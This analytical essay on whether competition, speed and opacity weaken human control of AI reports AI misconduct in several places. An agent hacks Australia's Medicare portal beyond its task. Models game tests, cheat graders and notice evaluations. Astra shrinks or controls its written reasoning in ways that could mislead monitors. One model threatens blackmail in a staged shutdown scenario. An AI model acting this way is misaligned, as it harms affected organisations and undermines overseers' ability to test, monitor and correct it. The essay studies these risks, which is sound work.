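AI Impacts compares the second premise to stopping a car. The car travels some distance before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes won't prevent a crash if the obstacle is too close. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, applies the same idea to warnings. If highly capable AI arrives soon after the first serious accident, researchers and governments have little time to learn from it.

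"Speed" can mean four things in this argument. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. New AI systems may follow one another faster than comparable technologies did. AI may produce other technologies, such as weapons, faster than people could. And society may change faster. Each claim needs its own evidence, since an AI system can write a program in a minute without hospitals reorganising their wards any sooner.

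The third premise is the hardest to establish. The second premise shows only that people lose some control as events speed up, and they could lose a good deal of control and still have enough. AI Impacts also lists the objection that the argument applies to many technologies, most of which did not threaten humanity. The argument therefore needs evidence that AI is changing unusually fast to show that AI is different.

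### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, mostly software work. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to 50%. The model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person three hours.

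*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in just under three years. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year (*metr time horizons now 10x year*, LessWrong). By November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, horizons would grow about 100-fold while a law that takes 24 months was being made.

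The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that are too hard for it, and METR was running out of them. Lee gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In May, METR called any value above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

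In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They did much worse at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

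Epoch AI's capability index depends less on any one set of tasks. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the index's recent rise of about 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months, so the two measures roughly agree.

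The same progress also looks more impressive on one scale than on the other. Over two years, it would lengthen tasks 64-fold but add only 30 points to the index, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Neither number measures how much more useful or dangerous the models become.

METR's benchmark results also don't measure how well AI does ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, and rarely penalize a mistake. He wrote before the November update, which made some tasks more open-ended. Naam compares the benchmark with data from inside two AI companies. He finds that AI agents handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. Projections from benchmarks are 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. Part of the gap comes from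 how METR times its tasks, because a specialist who knows the material can sometimes finish up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses for comparison.

For the delay formula, whether this gap is growing matters more than its size. If real-world horizons were 33 times shorter but doubled every four months, they would reach the benchmark's present level in about 20 months. Naam says they are growing much more slowly, but OpenAI's own figures for harder tasks suggest faster growth. Its agents succeeded more often in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete about one time in four more than doubled in seven months. AI may therefore be improving quickly at occasionally finishing long tasks, and more slowly at finishing short ones reliably. People can safely leave an AI system unsupervised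 only if it is reliable, but a system that succeeds one time in three can already speed up research or break into a computer.

### How long real responses take

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI had assigned the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent hacked the portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency. It took both public and non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

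| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the breach | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | to 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | to 19 September | 9 |
| The prime minister tells the public | to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, nearly three months after the agent had used it. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

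Rapid progress in AI does not explain the failure, because a quantity that doubles every four months grows by only about 70% in 97 days. The failure involved speed in AI Impacts' first sense, since a machine acted in one morning and people took three months to respond. Much of that delay was avoidable. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that sharing partial information would have been better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organisations immediately.

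Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed. The amendment took only about eight months from proposal to law, however, so the EU can move quickly when a deadline is near.

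American states have been faster. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, took effect about a year after it was introduced. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. In those nearly nineteen months, a quantity that doubles every four months grows about 25-fold.

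### Why legislatures are slow

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. He thinks government measures in 2026 were at least a year behind the technology. His company helps set the pace of AI development, but that has no bearing on whether his explanation of the delay is right.

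Legislators who act early, Amodei says, have to guess which dangers will appear. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary rules, which missed some of the biggest risks while minor requirements could take up almost all the compliance effort. A company can rewrite such rules much more easily than a legislature can change a law. Legislators who wait know more about the danger but may be too late to manage it. Amodei therefore supported laws that required only transparency at first, and now wants binding tests before release and government power to block unsafe models.

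The same essay contains an example in which slow institutions keep control. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and Amodei worries that AI will overwhelm the regulators with candidates. But even then, companies couldn't sell the drugs without approval, whereas AI developers can usually release a model unless someone stops them. Slow institutions lose control mainly when change can go ahead without their permission. The power to block releases that Amodei proposes would partly solve this problem for AI, but it would not cover models that developers use only internally, like the one that hacked Medicare.

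### Could people keep up?

AI can also speed up detection and response, which is one of AI Impacts' own counterarguments. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing its agents' past activity, and its AI models now help it search about 50 petabytes of these records, according to Information Age. People could not read that many records. The review costs more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

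But faster detection shortens only part of the cycle. If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach at once, and every other step had taken as long as it did, the public would still have waited 43 days. AI could also help officials understand a report and draft a response, but somebody with authority has to be willing to act. A human reviewer needs evidence, time, authority and a practical way to change the outcome, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, and without these even a quick approval is a formality.

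On the other hand, people can decide faster when they need to. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over Covid-19. Governments can also decide in advance, as an electrician does by fitting a fuse so that nobody has to react to a short circuit. A rule that automatically stops training when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability would work similarly.

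Both replies have limits. Congress acted fast in 2020 because everyone could see the emergency, but the first sign of trouble in AI may be a test result inside one company. A fuse protects only against dangers that someone foresaw, and its owner can remove it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Still, these examples count against the third premise. They suggest that people could keep a meaningful role in fast events if they prepared, but they don't show that people will prepare.

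### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Most of the effects on society come only with adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and caution to slow adoption further in fields where mistakes can kill, such as medicine. If they are right, governments can infer little from a rapidly rising line on METR's chart about how much time they have.

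The data for 2026 largely support them for the wider economy. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to answers to the same Census Bureau question that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August. At that rate, the share would double in about 28 months. Over the 24 months a law might take, adoption would grow 1.8-fold, while the length of task that models can complete would grow 64-fold. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* shows faster growth among the largest companies. Among those with revenue above $1 billion, the share using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

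These surveys measure how many organisations use AI, but not how much they hand over to it. A firm that used a chatbot last year and now lets AI agents sign its contracts counts as one user in the Census figure both years. Adoption is also much faster at some companies than others. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September. If AI speeds up AI research, the companies adopting it fastest are also the ones where its use does most to speed up further progress.

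Slow adoption also offers little protection against AI systems that act on organisations which never chose to use them. No customer had adopted the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary security failure, which better defences can prevent, and Kwon did tell the Australian inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". But organisations have to adopt those defences too, and a hospital that takes five years to introduce an AI system for its patients may take just as long to protect itself against other people's AI systems.

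## How poor understanding of trained models weakens control

More time would help people steer AI only if they could predict how their decisions would change the systems they build. Developers don't choose the mechanisms that training produces inside a network, so their decisions can have large effects that they did not intend.

Suppose a developer trains a model to summarise company reports, and every report in the training data has its conclusion in the last paragraph. The model could learn to look for the main conclusion or to paraphrase the last paragraph. Both methods earn the same score in training, and the difference appears only when a customer uploads a report that begins with its conclusion. Nobody can read the numbers in the network and work out which method the model learned. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tells Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could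 Kill Us All* that even when a model threatens someone, its makers cannot find a faulty line of code and correct it.

Even without understanding the network, the developer could catch the mistake by testing the model on reports with different layouts. It could also have the model write out its reasoning, or look for clues in the network's internal activity. All three methods improved or ran into problems in 2026, and none can yet replace an explanation of how the network works.

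### Why training can reward cheating

Before his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano told reporters that "we are not very good at directing the AI systems we create," according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. According to the lecture summary in Christiano and Wiblin, current training methods produce models that "want high scores" and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. "Want" here doesn't require feelings, only that the model's behaviour follows the score when the score and the developer's purpose conflict. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) compares such a model to a pupil who gets hold of the test answers instead of learning the material.

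Developers can penalise cheating, but a simple calculation shows why that may not be enough. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a result that looks correct, nothing for a failure, and loses *c* points if the grader catches it cheating. Honest work succeeds with probability *h*, and the grader catches cheating with probability *q*. Honest work then earns *h* on average, while cheating earns (1 − *q*) − *cq*. Cheating pays better whenever

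*q* < (1 − *h*)/(1 + *c*).

If a model earns 1 point for an accepted answer, earns nothing for an honest failure and loses 1 point when caught cheating, then a model that can solve a task honestly 80% of the time gains by cheating only if the grader catches less than 10% of attempts. A model that can't solve the task at all gains by cheating unless the grader catches at least half. Raising the penalty to 9 points lowers the second threshold from 50% to 10%, but training can still reinforce any kind of cheating that graders catch less often than that. This fits Christiano's warning that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. Hard tasks need the best graders, but these tasks are often the hardest for people to grade.

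The calculation treats each task separately, but training may also teach a general habit of staying within the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released that September, gives evidence that training can do this. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test from very hard security problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, attacked the target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating in other tasks but had not trained Astra on this situation, so the training seems to have carried over.

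### What tests of behaviour can establish

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own test and got the opposite ranking. It gave the models difficult security tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident, and checked whether they attacked software projects outside the task. The Next Web reported the comparison in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

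| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: looks for a way around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: attacks a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: completes an attack on an outside software project | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both organisations can be right, because each test measures behaviour under its own conditions, and small changes in those conditions can greatly affect the results. In AISI tests that OpenAI describes, such behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A developer who doesn't know the mechanism can't predict which other changes would matter as much.

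Even under fixed conditions, rare failures are hard to rule out. A model that fails with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of showing no failures in *n* independent runs, and that chance stays above 5% as long as *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. Apollo Research ran a simulated research task 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra never falsified the data. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.015%. If agents did similar work a million times a day, they could fail 150 times a day.

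Test awareness is a bigger problem, because extra runs don't solve it. Apollo found that in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises half of them regardless of what they contain. Its failure rate in real use would be twice the measured rate, which a cautious developer could allow for. If it recognised 99% of tests, the real rate would be a hundred times higher than the measured one. The share of samples in which a model mentions being tested is only a minimum for the share it recognises, since it may recognise others without writing so. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time it had, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

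Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. If it attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be fake, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But OpenAI adds that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then exceeded their instructions.

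Developers can make tests harder to recognise by using real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer of these flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Stated recognition of tests therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated recognition might.

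A failed test is easier to act on than a passed one, because one clear failure proves that a problem exists. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI could act on the results without first having to explain the model's behaviour. This safeguard works only if the tests trigger the problem and the company is willing to give up the release.

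### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have other models monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. The method works because a network can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word. If a model cannot carry out a complicated plan without writing part of it down, a monitor has a chance to see the plan. But simple misbehaviour may not need any written reasoning. OpenAI researchers and others called the method valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

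OpenAI found that a monitor could learn substantially less from Astra's written reasoning than from that of earlier models. Most of the drop occurred because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, though not in every test. Astra also has less need to write out its reasoning. AISI's results suggest that the tasks it can complete without any written reasoning may have become about ten times longer.

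Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI asked the models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words), GPT-5.5 followed the rule only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra managed it 60.9% of the time. When Astra was told to think about anything except the history question it had to answer, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still gave the right answer. A model with this much control could in principle write reasoning that misleads its monitors.

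When OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave secretly, Astra sometimes escaped detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in unrelated text. If it cannot, the danger is limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. Monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better, and in one test of sabotage, a specialised monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. But actions are less informative when a model deliberately does poor research, because the model may instead lack the skill to do better.

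OpenAI does not know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward particular ways of reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. OpenAI had full access to the training process and made preserving readable reasoning a core research goal, but it still produced a model with less readable reasoning. This is direct evidence that poor understanding weakens a developer's control over its own product.

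The change also makes the favourable result from the replayed coding tasks harder to interpret, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour there by judging the models' reasoning. A model whose reasoning reveals less could be flagged less often without behaving better. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* similarly suggests that some of Astra's apparently better-aligned behaviour may be a warning sign. The test with the planted target doesn't have this weakness, because it measured whether the model attacked.

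Future model designs may further reduce the value of written reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. A standard would help because a company that keeps its model's reasoning long and readable may otherwise have a slower, more expensive product than its rivals.

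### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activity inside a network represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a technique called the J-lens. For every word in a model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. When one of these patterns appears, researchers can infer that the model is processing the corresponding concept, even if it never writes the word.

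Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes tests of whether the patterns affect behaviour. Researchers had Claude complete a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed, so several parts of the network were using the same pattern.

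The researchers then used the lens to study test awareness. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who is having an affair also plans to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" appeared before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off such patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, and that reading its output would not have revealed this. Switching off the patterns may disrupt the model in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would blackmail someone in a real office.

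The lens also detected bad behaviour in models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage code. Its output included words such as "fraud" and "secretly" even when the models' code looked unremarkable. But finding a problem that researchers planted is easier than showing that a model has none. The patterns the lens detects make up less than a tenth of the network's activity, and each corresponds to a single word. A harmful mechanism could lie in the rest of that activity or involve something no single word describes.

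Christiano is looking for a more complete solution. In *Explaining computational phenomena* (2026), a lecture for mathematicians, he presents the conjecture that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. He argues from the history of mathematics that people might also find such explanations efficiently. If so, opacity is a temporary problem, and slowing AI development would give researchers time to solve it. But this work is at an early stage, and BetaKit reports that he thinks his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, has a chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

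### The black-box argument and its critics

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set out the general case for worrying about opacity:

1. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works.
2. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting random ones towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms that result.
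3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects.
4. If such systems are powerful, those effects may be catastrophic.

The first premise is doubtful. Brewers and bakers used fermentation for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was responsible. Farmers bred better crops and animals without knowing about genes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. In each case, long experience of reliable results took the place of an explanation. People also rely on pilots and surgeons without knowing how their brains work.

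But medicine also supports caution. AI Impacts points out that patients would often die by accident if drug developers were not careful. Companies therefore test a new drug on a few people first, then on larger groups, and regulators can stop the process at any stage. A developer could release AI models in the same gradual way, but this is difficult in a race, and it would have to repeat the trials every time it changed the model.

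A clinical trial also assumes that the drug works the same way inside the trial as outside it. Patients may react to knowing that they have taken a drug, so researchers give some of them a placebo. The drug cannot detect that it is in a trial, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them, which shows that a machine can defeat a test in this way without having any intentions of its own. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road, which is a reason to test AI models in real work as well. Regulators could then look for the responsible software and the people who had written it, but in an AI model a similar response to tests could develop during training without anyone having written it.

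This reply weakens the comparison with medicine but does not prove that opaque systems are catastrophic. Grace and colleagues list the objection that the argument does not establish how large the harm would be. An opaque model that recommends films, for example, can fail without endangering humanity. The fourth premise becomes more plausible as organisations give AI systems access to money, infrastructure and weapons, so it depends on the delegation that competition encourages. Reliable behaviour may be enough to control AI if people can verify it in the conditions that matter and limit the damage when a system fails.

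### Can AI fix alignment without an explanation?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives the best evidence that developers can correct models without understanding them. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten problems in smaller models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document, with five agents working on each problem at the same time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on several tests, so a method had to improve every test to score above zero. A separate check rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

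On a test the agents had never seen, the best method reduced the problem in all ten cases. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues caution that this wasn't a fair contest, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

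In another test, closer to what AI companies need, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. If a weaker model can reliably improve a stronger one's alignment, safety work might keep up with AI progress better than it would with human researchers alone.

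The improvements were partial. In comparison runs on flattery, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. The method also needs a good test for each problem, so it cannot work on undiscovered failures. Each experiment took half an hour, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only in tasks that last days. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

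The automated researchers cheated too. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. The study reported no methods from those attempts. But the monitors may have missed other cheating, and the final reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which could share the agents' blind spots.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI systems doing alignment research could mislead people even if the systems were honest. Much of this research involves judgements that nobody can score objectively, and automated researchers could make a systematic mistake in it that both people and other AI systems overlook. Developers would then believe that the next model was safe when it wasn't, which could be worse than knowing they had failed. This objection matters more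 for deciding whether a model that passes every known test is safe than for the ten problems that Chen and colleagues chose, where the tests were good enough to show progress.

### What outsiders cannot see

Even if a developer understood its models perfectly, other people would need access to that knowledge to influence what the developer did. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when AI development starts to go wrong.

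External testers often have little time and limited access. Apollo had three days to examine a nearly final version of Astra, and could read the model's reasoning at scale on only two of them. It compared Astra's test awareness with the older GPT-5.5's because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. To its credit, OpenAI published Apollo's unflattering conclusion and its own findings about reduced monitorability. But outsiders cannot check its statement that the architecture did not cause the reduction. Nor can they fully check METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind it.

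AI companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, since technical details can help rivals, and thieves could misuse a stolen model. But drug companies also have trade secrets, and they give regulators confidential trial data before selling a drug. AI developers could do something similar, and the leading companies have begun to promise independent evaluators a place inside their offices. Publishing research tools also helps. Anthropic released the code for the J-lens, so anyone can try it on open-weight models, but researchers still need the developer's permission to use it on the most capable closed models.

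## How competition, speed and opacity reinforce one another

AI companies keep secrets partly because they compete, so competition makes models harder for outsiders to understand. It also limits what developers learn about their own models, because testing takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less careful one. If a developer stops after 3,000 test runs without a failure, instead of 30,000, to keep up with a rival, the lowest failure rate it can rule out is ten times as high.

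Opacity in turn makes it harder to leave the race. In older industries where failures can kill, engineers often have to show that a system's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Nobody can yet show this for an AI model, and proving in advance that a model is dangerous is just as hard. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a company $10 billion and prevent an accident that would cost it $200 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above 5%. If the engineers can only say that the chance is somewhere between 0.1% and 20%, the board has little evidence to justify a certain loss of $10 billion to its investors.

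This effect depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers had to prove that a model was safe before training or releasing it, the same ignorance would slow AI development.

Speed also makes the race harder to leave, because the same technical lead gives a developer less time when its rivals improve faster. Suppose the leader's models can complete tasks twice as long as its nearest rival's. If time horizons double every seven months, the rival needs seven months to reach the leader's present level. At the faster recent rate, it needs about 3.6 months. If full precautions take twelve months and enmity is at its maximum, a leader in the race model has time for 58% of them at the slower rate and 30% at the faster one.

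Faster progress can widen a lead in capability without shortening it in time. A rival that follows the leader's path three months behind stays three months behind, but the leader makes more progress in those three months. Coming second is then worse, so the rival has more reason to take risks to catch up.

When AI systems do the research, fewer people understand what a company has built, because researchers learn much of what they know by doing the work. The investigation that followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an early example. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of what the agents had done, many of them millions of tokens long. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had to leave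 most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

These AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often uncritically adopted the views of the agents they were examining. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that their analysts had lied to them. But they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI. AI can therefore speed up an investigation while making its findings harder for people to check.

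### Taking away one mechanism at a time

Suppose there were no race, and the leading developers could all stop at once whenever they saw a danger. Somebody could then steer the development of AI, though perhaps badly, because the developers might misjudge a model that nobody understood or accept risks that the public would reject. AI's users would still compete with one another. The distributors who stopped checking their contracts, for example, could go on delegating decisions to the models they already had.

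Now suppose the race continued but progress was slow. If time horizons doubled only every five years, they would grow by about a third in the two years it might take to pass a law. Governments could learn from one generation of models before the next arrived. But they would still need a reason to cooperate. Climate change is slow and scientists understand its main cause well, yet countries find it hard to stop, partly because each one bears the full cost of its own emissions cuts and gets only a share of the benefit.

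Full understanding of AI models would remove more of the danger. A developer could check whether a model would deceive its users, and could prove to rivals and governments that a particular system was unsafe. If everyone agreed about the danger, some races would become stag hunts, which rivals can end if they trust one another. Scenarios in which an AI system hides its real goals would become much less likely. But the distributors' systems did exactly what their owners asked, so people could still lose influence by delegating a little at a time. They might even delegate faster, because they would have good reason to trust the systems.

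Competition alone can therefore produce a process that nobody steers. But if that process were slow and well understood, people would have many chances to correct it. The stronger claim that they would fail to correct it in time is hard to support unless the process is also fast or opaque.

### Necessary together or sufficient alone

The conclusion's probability depends on how the premises combine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that competition, speed and opacity each have a 60% chance of being strong enough to matter, and that these chances are independent. If the conclusion requires all three, its probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If any one of them is enough, the conclusion fails only when all three are weak, so its probability is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 94%.

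The mechanisms may also tend to be strong or weak together. Suppose, for example, that two worlds are equally likely, one in which each mechanism has a 90% chance of being strong and another in which each has a 30% chance. Each mechanism's overall chance of being strong is still 60%.

| How the mechanisms are related | All three are necessary | Competition and at least one other are necessary | Any one is enough |
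|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 22% | 50% | 94% |
| Partly correlated | 38% | 52% | 83% |
| All strong or all weak | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Two people can therefore agree about every premise and still reach very different conclusions, because a sceptic may get a low figure by treating every step as necessary, while a pessimist may get a high one by treating every mechanism as a separate route to disaster. Neither should assume that the mechanisms are independent, because they reinforce one another. The middle column fits the stronger claim best, and its figures change least with correlation. But they still depend on the invented 60% and on the assumption that strong mechanisms are sure to produce the result.

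Sienicki and Sienicki argue that different routes to AI catastrophe depend on different things, so they reject multiplying one list of factors for every kind. For example, a person can misuse a system that has very little autonomy, but a system would need a good deal of autonomy to escape its operators. They also warn that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole route. Proof that competition had shortened a company's tests would not show that anyone had lost control of AI.

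Safeguards are also less effective when their failures are correlated. Three safeguards that each miss one danger in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if they failed independently. If all three rely on the same AI model, they may miss the same one in ten. Using models from different companies might not fully solve this. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed models process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses.

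### The evidence dilemma

Governments may have to decide before anyone can estimate these probabilities well, because AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks appears slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may introduce useless or even harmful rules, and one that waits for proof may leave society unprotected. All three mechanisms make the dilemma worse, because opacity delays the evidence, speed reduces the time to wait for it, and competition gives companies a reason to keep what they know to themselves.

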